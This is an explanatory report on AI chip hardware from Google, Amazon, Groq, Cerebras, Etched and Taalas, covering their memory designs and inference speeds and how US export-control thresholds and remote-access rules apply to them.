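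Google now trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The seventh generation, Ironwood, is the newest that outside customers can generally rent. A full pod, a group of linked chips, has 9,216 chips and a peak speed of 42.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. At that speed, training the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 41 hours, or just over four days at 40% of peak, which is realistic for training.

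### Separate chips for training and serving

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Google had split its TPU line before, into the v5p and v5e, but the next two generations mostly followed a single design, according to Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026). ServeTheHome reported from the Hot Chips 2026 conference that Google split the line again partly because mixture-of-experts models send much more data between chips than earlier models did.

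The specifications below come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The last three rows repeat the earlier calculations with these specifications, for the same 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at 4 bits | 12,600 trillion FLOP/s | 10,100 trillion FLOP/s |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
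| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in a pod | 9,600 | 1,152, of which 1,024 active |
| Writing speed for one user | 93 tokens/s | 123 tokens/s |
| Users whose caches fit on one chip | 108 | 162 |
| TPP | 50,400 | 40,400 |

The 8i can do about a fifth less arithmetic per second than the 8t, but it has about a third more memory and bandwidth. It also has three times as much SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the 8i can therefore hold a larger key-value cache on the chip. But one user's cache in the running example takes up 1.3 GB, so most of it would stay in HBM unless the operator spread it over several chips.

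The links between chips differ more. The 8t's chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, which suits training, where most messages go to neighbouring chips. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip travels halfway round each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i links each chip directly to every other chip in a small group and then links the groups, so no message needs more than seven hops. This helps decode, which depends on short delays between chips.

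Google makes one chip mainly for training and another mainly for inference, but both can do either job. Google Cloud describes the 8i as suited to reinforcement learning as well as inference, and its TPP is about two and a half times that of an H100. If regulators exempted the 8i as an "inference chip", they would therefore also be exempting a strong training chip.

Google added two more versions on 9 November. The 8i Max has twice the arithmetic, SRAM and HBM bandwidth of the 8i and is meant for very long contexts. The 8tx is for confidential inference. A protected area in the hardware isolates the customer's data and the model's weights, which ordinarily have to be decrypted during processing. Google based the 8tx on the architecture of its training chip, the 8t (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*). In mid-November Google Cloud still listed all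 four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Amazon has the second-largest programme. Its Trainium chips, despite their name, both train and run models. Amazon rates Trainium3, released in December 2025, at 2,520 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with 144 GB of HBM and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the largest known Trainium user. In October 2025, Amazon opened a cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, the previous generation. The cluster has the same peak arithmetic speed as about 330,000 H100s.

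Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, an inference chip, in January 2026. Meta first built its MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements, a high-volume task that uses fairly stable models. It has since extended them to generative AI. All the big cloud companies other than Google still get most of their AI computing power from Nvidia.

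Demand for custom chips has grown quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. If all of them were Ironwoods, they would come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The same month, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029.

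The best available estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The world's stock had just passed 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so TPUs made up about a quarter of it (21% to 30%). Amazon's chips raise the share of custom chips further, but Epoch AI is less certain about Trainium than about any other chip it tracks, because its central estimates for Trainium rest on indirect evidence.

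That is a larger share than revenue figures suggest. Patel and Singh estimate that GPUs bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, which leaves only a fifth for every other kind of chip. One likely reason is that Google pays its suppliers for TPUs, while a company that buys an Nvidia GPU also pays Nvidia's profit margin. Forecasters who infer computing power from spending could therefore underestimate Google's.

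### Easy to score, and made by a few suppliers

The export formula is easy to apply to these chips because they do ordinary digital multiplication at a published rate and precision. Ironwood's TPP is about 36,900, and the two newer TPUs in the table have at least eight times the top-tier limit of 4,800. The easier review that let the H200 into China requires a TPP below 21,000, so none of these three TPUs would qualify. Trainium3 would meet that policy's technical limits, with a TPP of 20,160 and bandwidth well under 6,500 GB/s.

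The supply chain is also as narrow as Nvidia's. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, TSMC apparently makes at least the arithmetic dies of the eighth-generation TPUs on its 2-nanometre process. Broadcom reportedly helped design the 8t, while MediaTek took the lead on the 8i. Broadcom works on AI chips for all the big cloud companies. The chips need HBM, which only three companies make in quantity: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A cloud company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own still depends on the same factories, so officials who monitor those factories can count its chips too.

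Ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Renting chips across a border

A cloud company can keep a chip in Oregon and rent it to a customer in Shenzhen. Because the chip never leaves the country, its TPP does not affect whether the customer may use it. For chips that stay with their designer, the important question is therefore who may log in. Device rules still apply when Google sends TPUs abroad, and they may matter more in future, because Vahdat writes that some customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres.

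The best-documented cases involve Nvidia chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. These arrangements were open and broke no US law at the time. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. IAPS calculates that this would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%.

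The law allowed this because the Bureau of Industry and Security controls the export of goods, software and technology, and it concluded in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud services were none of these. A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) said the bureau had "no authority to require a license" for remote use. However, the law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) points out that giving a foreign customer remote access to controlled technology, as opposed to computing power, can count as an export. Americans who support certain activities abroad may also need a licence.

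The bureau clearly has the power to control hardware shipments, and its November 2026 rule narrows the gap by basing those controls on who will rent the chips. The rule would apply to shipments to a new data centre in Malaysia that planned to serve ByteDance. Supplying a data centre in the United States involves no export, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent TPUs there under this part of the rule.

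Closing that gap probably requires an act of Congress. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the bureau control remote access directly. The bureau would still have to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover, so the act would not ban anything by itself. The Senate had not voted on its version by the end of July.

The two versions differ on which cloud services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services, where the customer rents the machines, such as part of a TPU pod. It would not cover a customer who trained a model on the same chips through a managed training service, so IAPS recommends adding managed services. The House text appears to go further and include finished software, which could give the bureau power over who may use an American AI model. IAPS doesn't reject that power but warns Congress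 to define it carefully.

A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports would help only if the companies looked for misuse and were willing to lose the customers they reported.

Governments can control the use of rented chips more easily than that of exported ones, because a cloud company can close an account in minutes, whereas nobody can recall an H20 from a data centre in China. But closing the account after a training run doesn't stop a customer who has already downloaded the weights from running the model elsewhere. Cutting off access can stop inference on rented chips at any time, because the customer needs the chips to generate every token.

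## Groq and Cerebras: chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

The American companies Groq and Cerebras design chips that keep all of a model's weights in SRAM, whereas even Google's TPU 8i, with its extra SRAM, keeps most of a model in HBM. Groq and Cerebras chips can generate text for one user many times faster than a GPU, but a large model takes up a great deal of their silicon. They also matter for export controls because they don't need HBM, which the United States controls separately.

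### Fast memory with little room

SRAM stores each bit in a few transistors on the processor die. Designers can place a block of it beside each group of arithmetic units, and all the blocks can deliver data at the same time. HBM sits in separate stacks, so its data has to cross the connections to the processor. SRAM's main drawback is its size. Cerebras (2026) notes in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that SRAM takes up more space and costs more than DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks.

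The table compares two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the newer Rubin, with the latest chips from Groq and Cerebras. The Groq 3 figures come from Nvidia, which now sells the chip, and the Rubin figures come from CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

| | H100 | Rubin | Groq 3 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 80 GB of HBM | 288 GB of HBM | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 44 GB of SRAM |
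| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 150 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Full reads of that memory per second | 42 | 76 | 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Chips needed for 70 GB of weights | 1 | 1 | 140 | 2 |

An H100 whose memory is full of weights can generate at most 42 tokens a second for one user, because it has to read all the weights for each token. A Groq 3 chip could read its share of a model's weights 300,000 times a second if the rest of the system could keep up.

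The roofline rule also shows how much SRAM reduces the memory bottleneck. Groq 3 performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference*. That is eight operations for each byte it can read. Decode for one user needs two operations per byte, so Groq 3 can use a quarter of its arithmetic capacity, while the H100 can use about a third of one per cent. The weight multiplications become compute-bound at four simultaneous users on Groq 3 and at about 300 on the H100.

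The drawback of on-chip memory is its small capacity. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples needs 140 Groq chips for its weights alone. Each user with 8,192 tokens of context adds a key-value cache of 1.3 GB, which fills nearly three more chips. Nvidia sells Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips, which together hold 128 GB, less than the 141 GB of a single H200. Once the weights are loaded, a rack has room for the caches of 43 such users, and two Cerebras wafers have room for 13.

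### Groq's compiler and Nvidia's racks

When a model is spread over 140 chips, the chips have to pass results to one another many times for each token, and every wait slows the answer. Groq deals with this by fixing the timing of the whole calculation in advance.

On a GPU, hardware decides during the run which work to do next, and caches keep copies of data the chip may need again, so the time an operation takes varies. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains that Groq left out this reactive hardware and gave all control to the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip. The compiler can predict what each chip will be doing at every clock cycle.

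The compiler also plans the traffic between chips, each of which works as both a processor and a router. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026), the network has no hardware flow control, the mechanism that makes a sender wait until the receiver is ready. The compiler has already worked out when one chip will send a result and when the next will use it. Because the schedule is known in advance, a rack can also request extra current before a burst of work, which cuts voltage dips by 60%.

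Groq, founded in 2016, calls its design a language processing unit (LPU). Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reported that Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology in December 2025. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and other staff moved to Nvidia, but Groq stayed independent and kept its cloud service. CNBC put the price at $20 billion, while a later Reuters report, carried in The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market* (2026), put it at $17 billion. Nvidia presented Groq 3 in March 2026. By late August, Groq 3 racks were in full production, with Nebius as the first cloud provider to adopt them.

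Nvidia sells the LPU as a companion to its GPUs. The GPUs read the prompt and can also handle attention, the part of decode that uses the key-value cache, while the LPUs do the rest of decode. The caches can then stay in the GPUs' HBM, which avoids much of the capacity problem. In another arrangement, called speculative decoding, one system drafts several tokens ahead and the other checks them, so the two systems exchange only the drafts and keep separate caches.

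The best public measurement is from a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, whose results Nvidia published in August. A Groq 3 system generated 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, with contexts of 100,000 tokens. At one byte per weight, an H100's memory bandwidth would limit it to 108 tokens a second for one user, even ignoring the time needed to read the cache. ServeTheHome reports that one rack can decode 11,000 tokens a second with the same model, but doesn't give the context length or the number of users.

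At 3,400 tokens a second, each token takes about 294 microseconds. Reading the 31 GB of weights would take 207 microseconds if the chips read their shares one after another, but less than one microsecond if all 256 read at once. How the compiler divides the work can therefore matter more than each chip's bandwidth.

### Cerebras's wafer

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Cerebras makes one chip from the whole wafer. Its current chip, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, the area of 57 H100 dies, and has 900,000 cores. The company argues that communication is the bottleneck in AI computing, and that data moves much faster within a chip than between chips. When the 70-billion-parameter model runs on two wafers instead of 140 chips, nearly all the data transfers happen within a wafer.

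Cerebras had to find ways to make working chips the size of a dinner plate, and to power, cool and package them. It sells the WSE-3 inside a complete system, the CS-3.

The prospectus states that Cerebras answers up to 15 times faster than leading GPU-based services on open models. It also states that the WSE-3 has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. The wafer has about 29 times as much silicon as the B200 package, so its advantage per square millimetre is still about 90-fold. This figure compares SRAM with HBM and does not account for HBM's greater capacity.

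In Nvidia's August benchmark, the nearest competitor ran at about 850 tokens a second, a quarter of Groq 3's speed. Nvidia didn't name the competitor, but ServeTheHome thinks it was the CS-3. The result is weak evidence of which design is better value, since Nvidia chose which result to publicise and the two systems may have contained very different amounts of silicon.

Unlike Groq, Cerebras also sells its chips for training. Its prospectus says many customers have trained models on them more than ten times faster than on GPU systems of the same generation.

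### How the WSE-2 escaped the 2022 rule

In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie pointed out in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* that companies could export Cerebras's previous chip, the WSE-2, without a licence. According to the article, the chip fell below the thresholds of 3A090 even though it had 123 times as many cores as Nvidia's A100, 40 GB of SRAM and more than 12,700 times the A100's bandwidth between cores.

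Gupta and Reddie's conclusion was probably right, but it doesn't follow from their account of the rule. In that account, either a transfer rate of 600 GB/s or enough processing power would bring a chip under control, and the processing threshold almost exactly matched the A100's processing power. The WSE-2 could have stayed below that threshold only if each of its cores had been less than 1/123 as fast as an A100 core, which is hard to believe of a chip they call a formidable rival to Nvidia's GPUs.

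The rule in fact required both, and the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) also treats the transfer rate as a precondition. That rate covered only data entering or leaving the chip, so it included the results that GPUs in a group share over outside links but not the same kind of traffic within the WSE-2's single wafer. Gupta and Reddie don't give the speed of the WSE-2's outside links, but they argue that such links hardly matter when the data and the computation are on one chip. The transfer-rate condition is therefore almost certainly why the WSE-2 escaped the rule.

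The chip was still subject to some controls. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* describes a lower category, 3A991.p, that covered any chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s. Here, meeting either condition was enough, but the restrictions were much lighter than those under 3A090.

Gupta and Reddie wanted officials to set thresholds for particular workloads, using the roofline model and public benchmarks, and to update them every two years. They thought the WSE-2 mattered mainly for convolutional neural networks, which are common in image recognition. Cerebras has since found its largest market in language models, so a threshold based on the use expected in 2023 could have missed the chip's most important use.

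The Bureau of Industry and Security chose a simpler test. Its October 2023 rule, issued a month after the article, replaced the transfer-rate condition with the TPP and density limits, which closed the gap for Cerebras. The Cerebras prospectus confirms that the 2023 requirements cover components of the company's products, and that the company needed licences to send both its WSE-2 and WSE-3 systems to the United Arab Emirates.

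### Scoring the current chips

Groq 3's 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second give it a TPP of 9,600, twice the top-tier limit of 4,800.

The prospectus gives no arithmetic rate for the WSE-3, but a rough calculation shows that it must be well over the limit. If each of its 900,000 cores did one 16-bit multiplication and addition per clock cycle, the wafer would reach a TPP of 4,800 at only 167 MHz. At 1 GHz, an ordinary speed for a large chip, its TPP would be 28,800. Its performance density would then be only 0.6, because much of the wafer is memory, and SRAM on a processor die counts towards the die area. The rule covers the WSE-3 only because it includes a TPP limit that applies at any performance density.

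Smaller SRAM chips such as Groq 3 need little of their arithmetic capacity to generate text for one user, so a designer could cut that capacity until the chip's TPP was just under 1,600, below every limit in 3A090. The chip could still perform nearly 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough to use 100 TB/s of memory bandwidth for one user. That bandwidth is 30 times the H100's and 25 times the H20's. The chip would be poor at reading prompts and serving many users, and a buyer would still need 140 of them for a 70-billion-parameter model. But it would generate text very quickly, and officials could stop its export only by singling it out, as they did with the H20.

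Groq 3 meets both technical limits for the easier review that let the H200 into China. JD Supra explains that the bandwidth limit covers only traffic between the chip and DRAM, so Groq 3's 150 TB/s of on-chip memory bandwidth doesn't count towards it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security described the policy as covering chips already on sale in the United States when the rule was published on 15 January, two months before Nvidia presented Groq 3.

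Whether Nvidia plans to sell the chip in China is disputed. In March, Reuters reported that it was preparing a version for Chinese customers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's China-Ready LPUs Could Launch as Early as May; H200 Production Restarts* (2026) cites one of Reuters' sources as saying that this version wasn't downgraded. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the report "totally false", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version* (2026).

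In August, The Information reported that small shipments would begin by the end of the year and that Chinese customers had already placed orders. Its sources, two Nvidia employees, said the silicon was unchanged because it already fell within US rules. They also said Nvidia had rewritten the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China, where Nvidia can't sell Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, Nvidia replied that it had no LPU sales in China and no China-specific LPU in its plans. The reply doesn't rule out later sales of the standard chip. But the chip has a TPP of 9,600, so those sales would need a licence, and the employees presumably meant that it could qualify for the easier review.

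### Avoiding HBM but not the foundry

Most leading AI chips depend on three scarce inputs: a modern foundry, HBM, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory stacks to the processor with very fine connections. A chip with all its memory on the die doesn't need HBM or the packaging that goes with it, so a company that can't buy HBM could still build a fast inference chip.

Samsung makes Groq 3 on a 4-nanometre process, so chips that keep the model in on-chip memory don't have to come from TSMC. But Cerebras depends entirely on TSMC for its wafers and warns investors that moving to another foundry would take substantial extra work. It also needs its own unusual packaging to power and cool a whole wafer.

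A chip made on an older foundry process can have almost as much on-chip memory as one made on a newer process. TSMC made Cerebras's WSE-2 at 7 nanometres and its WSE-3 at 5 nanometres, but SRAM capacity rose only from 40 to 44 GB. A country with a 7-nanometre foundry and no HBM could therefore build wafers that hold nearly as much of a model as Cerebras's latest, though with slower or fewer cores.

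But such a country needs many more wafers to make up for the missing HBM. The WSE-3 stores just under 1 MB per square millimetre, so 70 GB of weights takes about 74,000 square millimetres of silicon, as much as 90 H100 dies. An H100 holds the same weights with one die and five stacks of HBM. SRAM designs therefore make controls on HBM and packaging less effective, but they make a country's supply of advanced wafers, and the machines that produce them, even more important.

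### What the speed costs

The number of chips needed grows in proportion to the model's size. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 Groq 3 chips, or about eight racks. It would fit on 23 Cerebras wafers or four Rubin GPUs. Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve these numbers, but the ratio of SRAM chips to GPUs would stay the same.

A large operator can spread that cost over many users, but GPUs serve many users at once more efficiently. According to ServeTheHome's description of Nvidia's curves, LPUs raise the top speed per user up to fivefold, but total output per unit of power falls as more of the work moves to them. When users can wait, GPUs alone are cheaper to run. Nvidia projects ten times more revenue per watt from adding LPUs to Rubin, but that estimate depends on customers paying higher prices for faster tokens.

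Some customers clearly will pay for faster responses. Coding agents may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and voice assistants have to reply within a fraction of a second. In January 2026 Cerebras announced a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. Amazon Web Services has agreed to become the first of the largest cloud companies to install Cerebras systems in its own data centres.

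Even so, Cerebras hasn't yet shown that the design is profitable. Its revenue rose 76% to $510 million in 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports an operating loss of $145.9 million. Cerebras's reported net profit for the year came from an accounting gain.

Cost matters less for export policy because a government, unlike most businesses, might accept it to get fast inference for a few military or intelligence users. But serving hundreds of millions of people this way would take far more wafers than using chips with HBM.

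### Licences for the Gulf

Before the OpenAI contract, Cerebras depended mainly on customers in the United Arab Emirates. In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) provided 62% of its revenue and the technology company G42 another 24%, according to Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. G42 is also an investor in Cerebras, and a US national-security review of that relationship led Cerebras to postpone its stock-market listing in 2024. It went public in May 2026, raising $5.55 billion.

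The October 2023 rule affected these sales because it extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to many more countries, including the Emirates. Officials were to presume approval for most of the added countries, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Cerebras still had to apply, and it now has licences to send its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI.

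The licences require Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures against diversion and misuse. If either side breaks the conditions, the US government can revoke a licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines. In three years, the company's wafers went from needing no 3A090 licence for any country to needing one for the customers that provided most of its revenue.

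## Etched and Taalas: chips for one architecture or one model

Groq and Cerebras chips can load any language model that fits. Two other start-ups set out to trade some of that flexibility for speed. Etched, in San Jose, planned a chip that would run only transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, but it had dropped that restriction by the time it shipped its first product in 2026. Taalas, in Toronto, builds the weights of a single model into the circuit. It has a working chip, which runs a small model from 2024.

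### Etched's transformer-only plan

A transformer compares each token with the earlier ones, in a step called attention, and passes the result through large matrix multiplications. When Etched announced its Sohu chip in 2024, it argued that this sequence of steps had hardly changed between GPT-2 in 2019 and Llama 3 in 2024. A chip that always runs the same sequence needs little control logic, so its designers can fill the space with arithmetic units. Etched estimated that only 3.3% of the H100's 80 billion transistors multiply matrices. A custom chip project costs $50–100 million, so Etched argued that a 1% saving would pay for one if a model costs $10 billion to run.

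In return, Sohu would not have run older image-recognition networks, the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 or the models that choose Instagram's ads. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if state-space models or another architecture replaced transformers.

The 3.3% figure makes the possible gain look larger than it is. Every chip needs memory and wiring as well as multipliers, and idle transistors take up space but use little power. Dally, Turakhia and Han estimate that overhead takes 13–23% of the energy in a GPU's matrix instructions, so eliminating it would save much less than the 3.3% figure suggests.

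Etched said that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B and replace 160 H100s. That figure must include prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. The test assumed prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, so 94% of the tokens were in the prompts. In the same comparison, Etched put the speed of eight H100s at about 25,000 tokens a second. If those were all answer tokens, each H100 would have had to run at almost four times its peak arithmetic speed to process the prompts too.

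The assumed workload suited a chip with a lot of arithmetic capacity. Each batch combined one user's whole prompt with the next token for 127 other users, so the chip would fetch the weights once for 2,175 tokens. Reasoning models would have suited the chip less because they write much longer answers, even though most are still transformers.

Sohu's score under the export rules would have been easy to calculate. For eight chips to generate 500,000 tokens a second together, each would have to perform at least 8,750 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, that gives each chip a TPP of at least 70,000, more than four times the H100's.

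### What Etched shipped

Etched (2026) announced in June 2026 that its systems were running Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which condenses what it has read into a summary of fixed size instead of keeping a cache that grows with every token. Etched had said in 2024 that models of this kind could make Sohu useless. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the change as a pivot to chips that support a variety of architectures. *How to Win the Largest Market in AI*, by two of Etched's investors (Raghuram and Wang, 2026), also says that the product is not a transformer-only machine.

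The new design aims to reduce heat more than wasted space. According to Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), the arithmetic blocks run at less than half the voltage of most AI chips. The energy a circuit uses per switch rises with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to about a quarter, though the circuit also switches more slowly. Etched can therefore run more blocks within the same power limit. A fast network also lets the chips in a cluster share one pool of HBM and SRAM, which should speed up decode.

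Those physical features are fixed. Etched's announcements don't list the operations the chip supports or explain how much of its control is in software. But a chip that runs both attention and Mamba's very different calculation must be quite programmable, and it is probably closer to Google's TPU 8i than to Sohu. Etched has kept its focus on inference, designing its chips to run models rather than train them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M*). The chips could presumably still do the decode work in reinforcement learning.

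Etched claims that its chips sustain over 80% of peak arithmetic on very large mixture-of-experts models, while other AI chips often sustain less than half. If so, an Etched chip could do at least 1.6 times as much work as a GPU with the same TPP. Outsiders have yet to confirm this. Converge Digest's *Etched Emerges from Stealth with $800M Raised for AI Inference Systems* (2026) noted that the performance claims rested on internal customer testing. In August, Etched (2026) published a statement from its first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, which said it was pleased with its early results. But Jane Street is not an independent source, because it also led the $700 million funding round that Etched announced the same day.

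Etched's announcements give no peak rate either, so outsiders can't calculate an exact TPP. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* describes the chip as full-reticle, meaning about as large as TSMC's machines can print. A chip of that size needs less than a third of the H100's performance density to reach the top-tier TPP limit of 4,800, so the export rule almost certainly covers it.

### Taalas's hard-wired weights

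Ljubisa Bajic, who had earlier started the AI chip company Tenstorrent, founded Taalas in 2023 with two former colleagues. Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The chip stores the model's weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory sets permanently through the pattern of metal connections.

In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Bajic says that one transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. SRAM usually needs six transistors per bit, or 24 to store the same weight, not counting those needed for the multiplication.

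Taalas keeps its method secret, but one design would fit Bajic's description. A four-bit weight can have only 16 values. Suppose these are the whole numbers from 0 to 15 and the input is 5. The chip calculates all 16 possible products (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 75) and puts each on its own wire. A weight of 3 is then a connection to the wire that carries 15. If 4,096 weights need the same input, they can all share those 16 products, and the chip only has to add up the products that the connections select.

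HC1 stores almost 10 million weights per square millimetre, averaged over the whole chip. Cerebras's WSE-3, which keeps weights in SRAM, would hold about 1.9 million at 4 bits each. A 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need about nine chips like HC1, or 7,300 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 37,000 on Cerebras wafers. TSMC makes HC1 on a 6-nanometre process, which is older than the WSE-3's, and the chip needs no HBM or advanced packaging. A country without HBM could therefore run a large model more economically by hard-wiring it than by using SRAM, if it needs only one model.

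### What the owner can change

HC1 also has some SRAM, which holds the key-value cache and small additions to the model. Owners can set the context length and load low-rank adapters (LoRAs), a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights.

An adapter adds a correction to the result of each matrix multiplication. If the fixed matrix is W and the input is x, the chip calculates Wx + B(Ax), where A and B are thin matrices that the owner can replace. For a W of 4,096 × 4,096, a typical adapter might use an A of 16 × 4,096 and a B of 4,096 × 16. Together, A and B have about 131,000 weights, 0.8% as many as the 16.8 million in W. That is enough to change a model's style or improve it at a particular task, but not to make an old model as capable as a new one.

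Owners may be able to change more than that. XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, an analysis that is partly conjecture, suggests that the ROM may store positions in a lookup table instead of the weights. An 8-bit entry could point to one of 256 values of 16 bits each. Since the chip loads the table when it starts, the owner could edit a value and so change every weight that uses it, which might let the chip run later versions of the same base model.

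A different model needs a new chip. Taalas changes only two metal layers to make one, and says it can turn weights it hasn't seen before into working cards in two months. A large model also needs many chips, each holding a different part of it. Taalas expects its second generation, HC2, to hold 20 billion parameters per chip, so DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion, would need 34 chips. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* points out that a fault in the last chip of such a set would delay all the others.

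### How fast HC1 is

*The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's announcement by Bajic, reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The company ran the test itself, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, reports on a trial of the public chatbot and gives speeds for other systems running the same model.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the measurement |
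|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1, public chatbot | Almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | About 230 | Nvidia |

The speed is real, at least in a chatbot. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026), the developer Simon Willison says the demo was so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot. The figures for power and cost still come from Taalas and people who work with it. Bajic says a card uses about 200 watts and a ten-card server uses 2,500.

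Comparing speeds for a single user favours HC1, because GPUs are more efficient when they serve many users at once. Llama 3.1 8B needs 64 KiB of cache per token at 8 bits. With 256 users who each have 2,048 tokens of context, the textbook formula used earlier gives an H100 about 20,000 tokens a second in total, or 79 for each user. If HC1 serves one user at a time, the H100 could match its total output, but each user would wait about 200 times as long for an answer. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, so HC1 would generate about three times as many tokens per joule. That saving is useful but well short of the tenfold reduction in power that Taalas advertises.

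HC1 also runs a worse version of the model. It stores some weights in 3 bits, which allow only eight values, and others in 6. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with GPUs. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author works for Taalas as a contractor, says the low precision "clearly impacts model quality". HC2 will use a standard 4-bit format. A fair speed comparison would give the GPU the same low-precision weights or compare systems that answer equally well, and Taalas's published chart does neither.

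### AMD and the bet on stable models

On 6 August 2026 AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reported in October that the companies expected the deal to close in the fourth quarter.

The purchase suggests that AMD takes the technology seriously, but hard-wiring a model into a chip pays only if customers keep using that model for long enough. If fabrication takes two months and the developer replaces the model six months after release, the chips are useful for four months. If the model lasts two years, they are useful for 22 months. The Kaitchup puts HC1's cost at about $0.0075 per million tokens. If Taalas charged that price, a card generating text nonstop for one user would earn only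 about $4,000 a year, so it would have to be cheap or stay in use for a long time.

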